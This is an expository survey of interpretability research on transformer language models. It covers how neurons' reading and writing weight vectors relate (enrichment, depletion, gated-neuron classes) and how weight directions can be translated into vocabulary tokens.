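Suppose an ungated ReLU neuron has no bias, and its reading and writing vectors both have length 1. If the stream vector has a component of 2 along the reading direction, the activation is 2, so the neuron adds twice its writing vector. A cosine of 0.7 between the two vectors would raise the component along the reading direction from 2 to 3.4, and a cosine of −0.7 would lower it to 0.6. In both cases, the part of the writing vector at right angles to the reading direction has length √(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.71, so the neuron also adds a vector of length about 1.43 in a direction it doesn't read.

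The cosine's sign shows whether an active neuron strengthens or weakens the component it reads, and its size shows how much of the neuron's output lies along the reading direction. The change in the component also depends on the lengths of the two weight vectors. If L is the product of those lengths, a component c becomes c(1 + L cos θ). With a cosine of −0.7, an L of about 1.43 erases the component, while an L of 2 overshoots and turns 2 into −0.8. In a real model, layer normalisation also divides the neuron's input by s(x), so the same neuron removes a larger fraction of the component from some stream vectors than from others.

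### Neurons that erase and neurons that preserve

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that neurons with strongly negative cosines delete information from the stream, freeing directions for new information. They also noted that these neurons might do so only under certain conditions.

Gurnee and colleagues measured the cosine between neurons' reading and writing weights in GPT-2, and Gerstner and Schütze report that its values lie roughly between −0.8 and 0.8. The chance level in GPT-2 small is about 0.04, so training clearly relates a neuron's two vectors. Even at a cosine of 0.8, 36% of the writing vector's squared length lies outside the reading direction. A high cosine was also one of the properties that distinguished "universal" neurons, which behave alike in separately trained copies of a model. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons were universal.

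Kearney (2023), in the MIT master's thesis *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, found the same pattern while looking for communication between layers. Kearney compared every writing direction in GPT-2 medium with every reading direction in the model, and did the same for GPT-J, a larger open model. For most layers, the writing directions best matched reading directions in the same layer, and many neurons' writing directions matched their own reading directions. If layers mainly passed information forward, the best matches should have been in the next few layers. Kearney called a neuron an "erase" neuron if it writes against its reading direction and a "preserve" neuron if it writes along it. Preserve neurons might protect a feature in superposition from the noise that other neurons add when they write to overlapping directions.

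Kearney ran the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English, through GPT-2 and examined a few neurons of each kind from layer 1, which seemed to contain the most. After an erase neuron had added its output, the stream's components along its reading direction were closer to zero and less spread out. The cosine alone nearly guarantees this, but other neurons in the layer could undo the edit, so Kearney also checked how closely the whole layer's output along that direction followed the incoming signal. The correlation was modest with the erase neuron in place and rose substantially without it. For preserve neurons, the correlation was high and vanished or reversed when Kearney removed the neuron. In these examples, one neuron largely determined how its layer treated a direction. But Kearney examined only a few neurons, all from one layer, and measured their effect on the stream, not on the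 model's predictions.

Another test in the thesis is consistent with this result. Kearney looked for the single direction that best separated tokens that had already occurred in the text from new ones, where guessing would be right half the time. In the vector entering the MLP of layer 1, that layer's best reading direction and best writing direction each reached 94% accuracy, although nothing in the architecture requires writing directions to describe a layer's input. Directions from the SVD of either matrix reached only about 60%.

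### Most ungated neurons write against what they read

To test whether erase neurons are rare exceptions, Oh and colleagues trained GELU models with 29, 124 and 405 million parameters on web text, three copies of each. For every neuron, they computed the dot product of its reading and writing vectors, after adjusting the reading vector for normalisation and for the average slope of the activation function on sample inputs. In the largest model, 83.2% of neurons had a negative dot product, compared with half before training. Among the 16 strongest neurons of each layer, the share was 98.5%. The effect is concentrated in few neurons, with between 133 and 471 of a layer's 4,096 neurons accounting for half of the sum of the squared dot products.

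The opposition between reading and writing weights depends on the structure of language. When Oh and colleagues trained small models on the same tokens in random order, the dot products of the strongest neurons summed to almost zero. On ordinary text, the dot products became negative within the first few percent of training, while they were still small in magnitude. Reversing the writing vectors of opposed neurons in a trained model shifted its output toward common tokens, so the sign also affects the model's behaviour.

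In another experiment, Oh and colleagues shuffled the writing vectors among the neurons of a layer partway through training and then let training continue. The reading vectors barely changed, while each writing vector turned toward the one paired with its new reading vector in an undisturbed copy of the model. When the shuffle came early enough, the model recovered its full accuracy even though its writing vectors had a cosine of only about 0.5 with those in the undisturbed copy. Training thus tends to produce particular pairings of reading and writing vectors, but a model can predict equally well with different ones.

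It is less certain whether opposed neurons clear memory. A neuron with a cosine of −0.7 adds more in a new direction than it removes from the old one, which is hard to reconcile with Kearney's description of erase and preserve neurons as computing no new concepts. Such a neuron may be replacing one signal with another. Consistent with this, Oh and colleagues found that about seven in ten neurons have an output that opposes their own reading direction and hardly changes the next-token scores, but affects neurons in later layers. They leave open why training favours such neurons.

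A neuron's own cosine also misses the editing that neurons do in pairs. If neuron A writes against what B reads, and B writes against what A reads, the two weaken each other's signals even when both cosines are zero. Oh and colleagues can detect such pairs by comparing the layer's Jacobian with its transpose. In the middle layers of their largest model, two-thirds of the similarity between the Jacobian and its transpose came from pairs of different neurons, and the rest came from neurons paired with themselves.

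### Three cosines for a gated neuron

A gated neuron adds Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out to the stream, so its three weight vectors have three pairwise cosines. Gerstner and Schütze classify these neurons by the cosines of w_out with w_in and w_gate. Reversing both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's output unchanged but flips the signs of cos(w_gate, w_out) and cos(w_gate, w_in), while cos(w_in, w_out) stays the same. The classification therefore uses the sign of cos(w_in, w_out) but only the absolute value of cos(w_gate, w_out). A cosine counts as nonzero if its absolute value exceeds 0.5, which gives six classes. The last column shows each class's share of the 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

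| Class | cos(w_in, w_out) | Size of cos(w_gate, w_out) | Effect while the gate input is positive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | strengthens the one direction it reads | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | strengthens w_in if the gate finds something else | 34.7% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | weakens the one direction it reads | 0.24% |
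| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | weakens w_in if the gate finds something else | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | between −0.5 and 0.5 | above 0.5 | adds or subtracts the gate direction, in proportion to w_in | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | between −0.5 and 0.5 | below 0.5 | writes in a direction that it does not read | 54.6% |

Gerstner and Schütze illustrate the classes with two directions, one for predicting "review" as the next token and one for expecting a verb. If w_in and w_out both point along "review" and w_gate points along "verb expected", the neuron is a conditional enrichment neuron. When a verb is expected, it strengthens the stream's "review" component, whether positive or negative. If w_gate and w_out point along "review" and w_in points along "verb expected", the neuron is a proportional change neuron. When "review" is present, it adds to the "review" component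 if a verb is expected and subtracts from it if not.

The third cosine, between the two reading directions, follows from the other two in clear-cut cases. For example, if w_gate and w_in both lie along w_out, they also lie along each other. At intermediate values, the other two cosines may not determine it. If w_out is halfway between two perpendicular reading directions, its cosine with each is 0.71, so the neuron counts as enrichment even though it reads two unrelated directions. Gerstner and Schütze call such neurons "atypical", and they make up 236 of the 260 enrichment neurons in OLMo-7B.

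For each class they chose one OLMo-7B neuron to examine closely. The number before the point is the layer, counted from 0 to 31.

| Class | Neuron | cos(w_in, w_out) | Size of cos(w_gate, w_out) | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 28.4737 | 0.71 | 0.505 | adds "review" where the stream already predicts it |
| Conditional enrichment | 28.9766 | 0.60 | 0.412 | adds "well" where both reading directions find it |
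| Depletion | 31.9634 | −0.85 | 0.722 | mostly subtracts "again" |
| Conditional depletion | 29.10900 | −0.58 | 0.499 | adds "these" where the stream predicts "today" or "nowadays" but not "these" |
| Proportional change | 30.10972 | −0.42 | 0.581 | adds "when" if it is missing and time words are present |
| Orthogonal output | 29.4180 | 0.07 | 0.406 | adds "there" where the stream predicts "here" |

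Two of the six neurons would change class if the threshold moved by 0.005. Neuron 28.4737 exceeds it by that much, and neuron 29.10900 falls short of it by less than 0.001. Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that the boundary between conditional and unconditional classes is somewhat arbitrary.

The threshold of 0.5 is far above chance, but it still allows the reading and writing vectors to differ considerably. OLMo-7B's stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine of two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016, which puts 0.5 at 32 standard deviations from zero. Even neuron 29.4180, which counts as orthogonal output, has a gate cosine 26 standard deviations from zero. Gerstner and Schütze find no cluster of neurons around zero when they plot the cosines, so many "orthogonal" neurons edit their input to some degree. However, a writing vector with a cosine of 0.5 to its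 reading direction has 75% of its squared length at right angles to that direction.

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the remaining 75% is often something new but related, such as "Dublin" when the neuron reads "Ireland", so they prefer "enrichment" to a term like "amplification". The cosine can't show whether the new part is related to what the neuron reads, or even whether it differs in meaning. For neuron 28.9766, 62% of w_out's squared length lies outside the plane of the two reading directions, yet all three vectors concern the token "well".

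### Enrichment in the early layers, depletion in the last

Gerstner and Schütze applied the classification to twelve gated models. In Llama-3.2-3B, which they treat as representative, 25% of all neurons write to a direction they read, and the share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. The median of cos(w_in, w_out) is highest in these early-middle layers and falls below zero toward the end, where proportional change and depletion neurons make up much of the remainder. The median moves from positive to negative in all twelve models, though the details vary. In Yi-6B, conditional enrichment neurons make up 68% of the first layer, then almost disappear before returning at about 25% per layer around layers 11 to 17. In OLMo-1B, which has 16 layers, conditional depletion neurons make up 17% of layer 9.

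To explain the shift, Gerstner and Schütze draw on *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024), which proposes that language models process text in four stages. The model first assembles tokens into larger units, then builds up features, then forms predictions, and finally sharpens them. Enrichment neurons might build features, for instance by adding facts about a country once its name has appeared. Depletion neurons might sharpen predictions by removing what the model no longer needs to predict the next token.

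The match between layers is weak evidence for a function. The case studies can't support the first half of the hypothesis, because all six neurons come from layers 28 to 31, far from the layers where enrichment is common. Gerstner and Schütze also chose them only from the 1,729 neurons, out of the model's 352,256, whose writing direction clearly promotes or suppresses a small set of tokens, and mostly picked the clearest case in each class. They looked more briefly at some unsystematically chosen neurons in layer 4. One of these responds to "Massachusetts" and has weights that relate to both Massachusetts and Boston, as the hypothesis predicts.

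A direct test would remove the enrichment neurons of the early-middle layers and check whether the model still builds up such facts. Gerstner and Schütze left such ablations to future work. They and two co-authors followed up in 2026 with *Weakening Neurons*, whose title describes weakening neurons as having "outsize influence". According to Oh and colleagues, the paper uses the same cosine to divide gated neurons into strengthening and weakening ones and compares them with mismatched pairs of vectors. The interventions by Kearney and by Oh and colleagues show that individual pairings and their signs matter in ungated models, but they don't test whether enrichment neurons assemble facts.

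### Two reading directions for one concept

In most gated neurons, w_gate and w_in are nearly perpendicular. In several of the case studies, both directions still concerned the same concept, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. Nearly perpendicular weights therefore don't necessarily mean that a neuron combines two unrelated conditions, because two perpendicular vectors can both be close to a third. In two dimensions, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, and each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). If (1, 1) represents a token, a neuron can use both vectors to detect it.

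Double checking makes a neuron more selective. If both reading directions were (1, 0), the neuron would respond strongly to any vector with a large positive first coordinate, whatever its second coordinate. With w_gate = (1, 0) and w_in = (0, 1), a strong positive activation requires both coordinates to be positive, which halves the region of inputs that can produce one. The vector (2, 2), which points in the token's direction, gives an activation of Swish(2) × 2 ≈ 3.5, while (2, 0) gives zero.

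For example, neuron 28.9766 has two reading directions with a cosine of 0.48, and both point toward "well". Its activations ranged from −3.7 to 18.6 over 20 million tokens from the model's training data. The highest was on the word "Oh" in a sentence that continued with ", well".

If the two checks disagree, the neuron subtracts its writing direction instead of adding it. The vector (2, −2) gives an activation of −3.5, so the subtraction is as strong as the addition would be for (2, 2). Neuron 25.8607 may use this. All three of its vectors relate to cities, and the opposite of its writing direction relates to national governments and villages. When the gate detects a city but the w_in check is negative, the neuron promotes these other meanings. This could help with a word like "Paris", which can stand for the French government.

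A cosine near zero between w_gate and w_in can mean either that the neuron checks two unrelated conditions or that it double checks the same concept. To tell these apart, one has to find out what each direction represents.

### What happens when the gate is negative

The effects in the table of classes assume a positive gate input. For a negative input, Swish is slightly negative, and the neuron does the reverse of what its class name suggests. Suppose w_in and w_out are the same unit vector, so that the cosine is 1:

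| Gate input | Component along w_in before | Activation | Component along w_in after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.19 | 5.19 |
| 1 | −3 | −2.19 | −5.19 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.81 | 2.19 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.81 | −2.19 |

With a gate input of −1, this enrichment neuron depletes. Because Swish(−z) = −e^(−z) × Swish(z), the reversed effect at −z is e^(−z) times as strong as the ordinary effect at z. This is 90% at z = 0.1, 37% at z = 1 and below 1% at z = 5, so the reversal matters most for gate inputs close to zero.

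Neuron 31.9634, the depletion neuron from the case studies, shows this in a real model. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated neurons, recorded its activity separately for each combination of signs. They describe the neuron with w_out pointing toward "again" and both reading directions pointing away from it. (Their earlier work reverses w_in and w_out, which describes the same neuron.)

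The gate input w_gate · x is positive and the linear input w_in · x is negative for 67.7% of tokens. If stream vectors pointed equally in all directions, this would happen for only 12% of tokens, because the two reading directions have a cosine of 0.72, which makes the angle between them 44 degrees, and 44/360 is about 0.12. In these cases the neuron subtracts "again", and the next token is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". Gerstner and Schütze earlier suggested that the neuron prevents the model from confusing these words with "again".

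Both inputs are negative for 17.3% of tokens. At these tokens, the stream points toward "again" along both reading directions, and "again" is often the correct next token, for example after "once". The product of two negative numbers is positive, so the neuron adds "again". The neuron therefore promotes "again" in the contexts where it fits best, even though the cosine between w_in and w_out is −0.85. These activations reach only 1.58, while the neuron's extremes are 3.48 and −5.12, so a researcher who looked only at the strongest activations would miss them. The strongest positive activations, which occur when both inputs are positive, show no obvious pattern.

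One neuron may not be representative, but *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) gives broader evidence that negative inputs matter. Kong, Ning and colleagues set negative gate inputs to zero in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B and left positive ones unchanged, which makes Swish behave like ReLU for negative inputs. They did this for neurons whose input distribution is far from a bell curve, which they call Wasserstein neurons after the distance they use to measure this. They judged the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text.

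Changing 2% of neurons in each layer was enough to double the perplexity of Llama and Mistral, and 5% was enough for Qwen. The same change to randomly chosen neurons had much less effect. To match the damage from changing the top 1% of Wasserstein neurons, Kong and colleagues had to change 20% to 50% of the neurons with the most bell-shaped inputs, depending on the model.

Kong and colleagues then compared two versions of each model with equal perplexity, one with the few Wasserstein neurons changed and one with many of the others changed. The first version lost far more accuracy in telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The second lost more on eight tests of reasoning, knowledge and reading. In Llama, errors on these tests rose by about 4 percentage points in the first version and about 11 in the second. Negative gate inputs therefore affect performance in some neurons, and grammar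 depends on a small group of these neurons. Kong and colleagues selected neurons by their inputs alone, so it is unknown whether this group consists mainly of enrichment neurons, depletion neurons or neither.

### Why does depletion come early in GPT-2?

In the twelve gated models, cos(w_in, w_out) is mostly positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. GPT-2 shows nearly the opposite. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons with strongly negative cosines, and Gerstner and Schütze note that these are mostly in early layers. They also cite a study of OPT, a family of ReLU models, in which some early neurons detect particular tokens and then suppress them. The GELU models that Oh and colleagues trained show a pattern like GPT-2's. Judged by the weights alone, opposition between what neurons read and what they write grows from the first layer to just before the middle, and in the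 second half a quarter to a half of the neurons strengthen what they read.

Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models are organised quite differently from older ones. That may be right, but part of the conflict could come from the measure. In ungated neurons, the sign of the cosine usually matches the sign of the average effect: Oh and colleagues found agreement for 96% to 99% of neurons in their two larger sizes of GELU model. For a gated neuron, the response to a small change in x follows from the product rule. The neuron's effective reading direction at x is

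Swish(w_gate · x) w_in + Swish′(w_gate · x) (w_in · x) w_gate,

where Swish′ is the slope of Swish. The first term has the sign of w_in only while the gate input is positive. Suppose a neuron's gate input is −1 for 90% of tokens and 2 for the rest. The average of Swish is then 0.9 × (−0.27) + 0.1 × 1.76 = −0.07. If w_in and w_out are aligned and the second term is small, this "enrichment" neuron weakens its input on average, although it strengthens it when the gate is open.

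Two findings suggest that this happens in practice. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation between cos(w_in, w_out) and how often the gate input is positive. Neurons that look more like enrichment neurons have a negative gate more often, which reverses their effect. In OLMo-1B, Oh and colleagues compared the sign suggested by the weights with the average effect on sample inputs. In the first layers, the weights indicated strengthening, but the measured effect was weakening. Judged by measured effect, the strongest neurons of OLMo-1B weaken what they read in every layer except the last, where they strengthen it. The results are similar for their largest GELU model, where the strongest neurons include strengthening ones only in the last two layers.

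The average effect of neurons in at least one gated model is therefore closer to that in ungated models than the cosines suggest. But Oh and colleagues tracked only the 16 strongest neurons per layer, while Gerstner and Schütze counted all of them. An average can also hide the most important cases, because a neuron that slightly weakens its input on most tokens may greatly strengthen it on the few for which its gate opens. Recording weakening and strengthening separately for every neuron in the twelve models would show how much of the difference from GPT-2 is real.

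## How can reading and writing directions be translated into tokens?

The angle between two weight vectors shows how they relate to each other, but not what either one represents. Vocabulary projection is a way to interpret each vector by translating its direction into tokens. The translation is exact in a model with a single attention layer. In deeper models, other layers sit between a component and the input and output tokens, so the translation is approximate, and it is poor for much of the network's depth.

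### Two token tables for an attention head

Elhage and colleagues derived the exact version for a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layers, leaving out biases, normalisation and position. Let e(t) be the embedding of token t, the vector that the embedding matrix W_E assigns to it. The vector entering the attention layer is then just the embedding of the token at that position, and the logits at position i are

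W_U e(t_i) + Σ_h Σ_j A_h(i, j) W_U OV_h e(t_j),

where OV_h is the OV matrix of head h and A_h(i, j) is the fraction of its attention that the head gives to position j. The first term depends only on the current token, so it can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each remaining term belongs to one head. The head computes its attention fractions from the scores e(t_i)ᵀ QK_h e(t_j), so two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, describe everything it does.

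| Table | Formula | What an entry gives |
|---|---|---|
| QK table | W_Eᵀ QK W_E | the attention score between a current token and a token it could attend to |
| OV table | W_U OV W_E | the change in one token's logit when the head attends fully to another token |

The tables can be studied separately. If we record the attention fractions on a text and hold them fixed, the logits become a linear function of the tokens, and the OV table alone determines what each attended token contributes.

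Together, the tables describe patterns of three tokens: an earlier token, the current token and a next token that becomes more or less likely. Many of the patterns that Elhage and colleagues found were forms of copying. For example, their tokenizer has a single token for " Ralph" with a space in front, but splits "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and promote "alph". In another pattern, an earlier "Israel" makes "nes" more likely after "K". These two tokens begin "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

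The tables also explain mistakes that would be puzzling if we saw only the model's outputs. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to "keep" when the current token is "in" or "at", and its OV table has entries of 3 from "keep" to both "mind" and "bay". After "keep … in", the head correctly adds 2.4 to the logit of "mind", but it also adds 2.4 to the logit of "bay", because the OV entries don't depend on the current token. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the weights of trained heads.

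Even an exact table must be read carefully. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it has 2.5 billion entries. Scores in the QK table can be compared only for the same current token, because adding a constant to all of that token's scores leaves its attention fractions unchanged. An entry near zero may mean only that another head already handles that token pair. Some heads also attend mainly by relative position, which the token table leaves out.

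### What eigenvalues reveal about copying and deleting

Because the OV table maps tokens to tokens, it can have eigenvectors, which here are weighted combinations of tokens. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to the combination raises the logits of that same combination. An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue might have positive weights on male words and negative weights on female words, so that attending to words of either gender raises the logits of words of that gender and lowers the logits of words of the other.

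This calculation doesn't require building the huge table. The table is the product of W_U W_O and W_V W_E, and multiplying these two factors in the opposite order gives a smaller matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues. For a head with 64 internal dimensions, that matrix is 64 × 64.

In a randomly initialised head, positive and negative eigenvalues are about equally common, and many are complex. In the trained one-layer model of Elhage and colleagues, 10 of the 12 heads had predominantly positive eigenvalues, which they interpreted as a sign of copying. They got the same impression from reading the largest table entries.

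Positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that every token promotes itself, however. Here is a made-up OV table for two tokens:

| | Attend to A | Attend to B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in logit of A | 4 | 3 |
| Change in logit of B | −2 | −1 |

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, yet attending to B lowers B's logit. The eigenvalues add up to the trace, 4 − 1 = 3, so all-positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues also point out that "copying" is a loose notion. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that carry over a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words without copying any particular word.

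Negative eigenvalues could indicate deletion, but this depends on where the head attends. Suppose a direction in the stream is an eigenvector of the OV matrix with eigenvalue λ, and the head gives a fraction a of its attention to its own position. If we ignore what the head adds from other positions, it changes a component c along that direction to c(1 + aλ). With λ = −1, full attention to its own position erases the component, and half attention halves it. The heads that Elhage and colleagues suspected of clearing space in the stream have large negative eigenvalues and attend mainly to the current token.

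If such a head attends to earlier positions instead, it lowers the logits of the tokens there. McDougall and colleagues describe heads that suppress a token the model is about to copy. But when Oskin examined positions where two tokens were competing to be the prediction, he found no sign of targeted suppression in six models. Removing the eight components that pushed hardest against the losing token raised its logit about as much as the same operation did for another candidate. Components push against every token all the time, so a negative eigenvalue is weak evidence that a head's purpose is deletion.

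### Pairing what a head reads with what it writes

Eigenvectors reveal only the directions that a head returns unchanged apart from scaling. For example, an OV matrix that sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to zero has only zero eigenvalues, even though it turns one signal into another. The singular value decomposition shows that the head reads (1, 0) and writes (0, 1) with strength 1.

For any OV matrix, the k-th entry of the decomposition pairs a reading direction v_k with a writing direction u_k. Multiplying v_k by W_Eᵀ ranks tokens by how strongly the head reads them along that direction, and multiplying u_k by W_U ranks tokens by how strongly the head promotes them in response. The signs of v_k and u_k are arbitrary but can only be reversed together, so the top of the reading list corresponds to the top of the writing list, and likewise for the bottom.

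The pairs become unreliable when two strengths are nearly equal. If both equal 10, rotating the two reading directions by any angle within their plane, and the two writing directions by the same angle within theirs, gives an equally valid decomposition. If they are 10 and 9.9, a tiny change to the weights can rotate the directions far. Only the plane that each pair of directions spans is then well defined, so a token list for a single direction may be largely accidental.

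In an MLP layer, the activation function breaks this pairing. For example, suppose a layer has one neuron that reads (1, 2) and writes (2, 1), and another that reads (1, −2) and writes (2, −1). Without an activation function, the layer would turn the input (0, 1) into (0, 4), and (0, −1) into (0, −4). It would read and write the vertical direction, and the decompositions of W_in and W_out would match up through the same patterns of neuron activity.

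With ReLU, the input (0, 1) activates only the first neuron, and the output is (4, 2). The input (0, −1) activates only the second, and the output is (4, −2). Reversing the input no longer reverses the output, and most of the output lies along the horizontal direction, which the linear version would pair with the other input direction. Decomposing W_in and W_out separately therefore gives two lists of directions with no basis for matching their entries.

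### How many singular directions does a task need?

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for the singular directions that GPT-2 small uses in particular tasks. They decomposed every head's QK and OV matrices and, separately, every MLP layer's W_in and W_out, and gave each direction an adjustable weight between 0 and 1. An optimiser lowered as many weights as it could while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. For all matrices except QK, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the suppressed part of the signal rather than deleting it. The replacement was the corresponding part from a similar prompt with a different answer, so that later layers still received realistic input.

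The three tasks were to name the recipient in sentences such as "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", to continue a text with a number larger than one already mentioned, and to choose between "he" and "she".

| Task | Directions kept | Same answer as the full model | Accuracy, reduced / full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 8.7% | 77% | 70% / 79% |
| Larger number | 4.8% | 33% | not applicable |
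| Pronoun | 3.2% | 86% | 75% / 77% |

A small share of directions preserved most of the behaviour in the recipient and pronoun tasks. The result for the number task is less convincing, because the reduced model gave the same answer as the full model only a third of the time. But several numbers are acceptable in that task, so two similar sets of predictions can easily have different top choices. The selected directions reproduced the full model's predictions much better than the strongest directions did, so a direction's rank in the decomposition is a poor guide to its importance for a task.

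Ahmad and colleagues then examined head 6 of layer 9, which earlier work had identified as important for the recipient task. Its seventh direction separates names, which scored 3.5 on average, from action words such as "went" and "gave", which scored −4.4. Its 28th direction responds to names, often more strongly at the first mention. For example, "Kevin" scored 5.2 the first time and 2.1 the second. The strongest direction mainly marks the first token of the text, whatever it is, so describing it with a list of tokens would be misleading.

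One result directly supports translating writing directions into tokens. In the pronoun task, certain directions favour "he" or "she", and changing the activation along them reversed the model's choice every time. But the method needs prompts both to select directions and to interpret them, so the weights supply only the candidate directions. The optimiser also can't rotate the singular directions, so it would miss a function that lies between two of them.

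### Translating every weight matrix

In a deeper model, the token tables describe only the direct paths from the embedding to a head and from the head to the logits. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) proposed using the same translation for all weights anyway. They worked mostly with GPT-2 medium, which uses one matrix E, with a column per token, for both embedding and unembedding.

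The argument relies on there being far more tokens than stream dimensions, so one can find a matrix F that recovers any stream vector x from its token scores Eᵀx, giving x = F(Eᵀx). A neuron's input r · x then equals (Fᵀr) · (Eᵀx), the dot product of two lists with one number per token, where Fᵀr describes the neuron and Eᵀx describes the stream. The same step turns a QK or OV matrix into a table of interactions between tokens.

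The identity holds for any vectors, even random ones, so it isn't evidence that tokens describe them well. It also requires all 50,000 numbers, and a person can read perhaps a hundred. The largest entries of Fᵀr represented the vector badly, so Dar and colleagues used the simpler Eᵀr, for which the identity is not exact.

Some of GPT-2 medium's 384 attention heads contain token pairs related by gender, geography, spelling or part of speech. These heads were chosen by hand, so the examples don't show how common such heads are. In about 5% of MLP neurons, the top 100 tokens for the reading direction and the top 100 for the writing direction had at least 15 in common. Two random lists of 100 tokens would share 0.2 on average. The shared tokens often concerned a single topic, such as months or body organs.

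This count leaves out neurons that erase what they read. If a neuron's writing direction is the exact opposite of its reading direction, the top tokens of one are the bottom tokens of the other, so the two lists of top tokens share nothing. Comparing the top tokens of one direction with the bottom tokens of the other would be just as informative, since most ungated neurons write against their reading direction, at least in the models that Oh and colleagues trained.

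Dar and colleagues also tested the translation on running text. For 60 film reviews, they compared the top tokens of each layer's output with the top tokens of the weight vectors most active in that layer. The lists overlapped more than when the outputs came from random other positions. This supports the translation less than it seems to, because active reading vectors resemble the stream vector by definition, and active writing vectors are part of the output. Almost any fixed translation, meaningful or not, would produce similar lists for vectors that are similar in the stream.

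A comparison between models avoids this problem. Two copies of BERT, an older language model from Google, trained from different random starting points share a vocabulary but no stream coordinates. Dar and colleagues translated the weights of both copies into token scores and matched their layers by similarity. Most layers matched the layer with the same number in the other copy, while without the translation the matches looked random. Token scores therefore carry some information about the weights of whole layers, even if the list for a single neuron is unreliable.

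Their other applications had mixed results. In one, they used the translation to pass a stream vector from GPT-2 medium to the last layers of a smaller GPT-2 that they had trained to classify film reviews. Accuracy was about 70% in three of eleven attempts and not clearly better than guessing in the rest. They also translated the changes that this training had made to the smaller model's weights. Changes to the weights that read from the stream (W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_in) often translated into words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence", but changes to W_O and W_out, which write to the stream, did not.

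### Does a neuron promote what follows its triggers?

Dar and colleagues call a neuron's reading direction its key and its writing direction its value. They take the terms from Geva and others, who earlier described MLP layers as key-value memories. In this account, the key detects a pattern in the text and the value promotes tokens that are likely to come next. If this is right, the tokens that a writing direction promotes should match the tokens that follow when the neuron is active.

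Oskin made this kind of comparison on a newly trained model with the design of GPT-2 small, covering both neurons and attention channels, which are the 64 internal coordinates of each head. Oskin identified the components that contributed most to each prediction, then checked how their writing directions ranked the predicted tokens. The typical rank was at the 86th percentile of the vocabulary, which is far better than chance but still leaves about 7,000 of the roughly 50,000 tokens ranked higher. Only a third of the predicted tokens were in the top 1% of the component's ranking, so the ten or twenty tokens an analyst would normally read usually don't include the one the component helped to predict.

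The match improves with depth. Oskin counted how often the predicted token was among the hundred tokens that a contributing component favoured most, and compared this rate with each model's baseline. The rate was 1.3 to 5.5 times the baseline in the middle half of the network, depending on the model, and 5 to 11 times in the last quarter.

Even in late layers, a neuron seldom stores a specific next token. The output of a typical contributing component has a cosine of only 0.07 with the direction that favours the predicted token over the others. When Oskin added up the outputs of all the main contributors, the cosine rose to 0.45, while the cosine with a different prediction's direction stayed near zero. Each component promotes a broad region of the vocabulary, and the predicted token is where many of these regions overlap. The key-value account is therefore roughly right for late layers if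 a "value" means a weak preference for many tokens.

### Most writing directions are no closer to tokens than random ones

That comparison included only components that had already proved important for some prediction. Oskin also tested writing directions in general, in six small models that differ only in how their MLP neurons process their input. For each writing direction, the test finds the highest cosine with any token's row of the unembedding matrix, after subtracting the average row from every row.

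Even a random direction's highest cosine with 50,000 tokens is well above zero. In the GELU model, which has 768 stream dimensions, it is typically 0.143, about four standard deviations of a single random cosine. A writing direction whose highest cosine is 0.14 may therefore seem to point toward a token even if it is unrelated to all of them. The table shows how far the median writing direction exceeds this chance level in each third of the network.

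| | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU model, MLP | −0.002 | −0.001 | +0.006 |
| GELU model, attention | −0.001 | −0.002 | +0.005 |
| Five other models, MLP | −0.008 to +0.003 | −0.006 to −0.001 | +0.022 to +0.042 |
| Five other models, attention | −0.007 to +0.021 | −0.002 to +0.001 | +0.026 to +0.066 |

Writing directions align with tokens no better than chance in about the first two thirds of the network. The main exception in these early layers is the attention of the ReLU model, at +0.021. Alignment rises above chance in the last third, but only barely in the GELU model, the closest of the six to GPT-2. The test can detect alignment with tokens, because the vector that enters the final normalisation scores 0.249.

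Oskin checked whether writing directions favour whole categories of tokens, which a direction could do without pointing closely at any one token. The sets of tokens favoured by writing directions were no more closely related than the sets favoured by random directions. Writing directions also didn't line up with the differences between singular and plural words or between tenses, although the embeddings represent both consistently.

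Medians can hide a few strongly aligned directions, especially in attention, where the model relies heavily on a small share of the channels. When Oskin weighted each channel by how strongly the GELU model uses it, the median head of the first layer scored 0.374, far above chance. The token table remains meaningful for this layer because it reads the embeddings directly, as in the one-layer model. In the last layer, the median head scored only 0.162.

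### Reading directions need the layer's own token vectors

Translating reading directions through the vocabulary is also unreliable, but Oskin found a remedy. To measure what a neuron responds to, Oskin placed each of 512 common tokens at the same position in 16 texts and averaged the neuron's activation for each token. Oskin treated the eight tokens with the highest averages as the correct answer. Multiplying the reading direction by the vocabulary matrix identified 7% of these tokens, compared with 1.6% for guessing.

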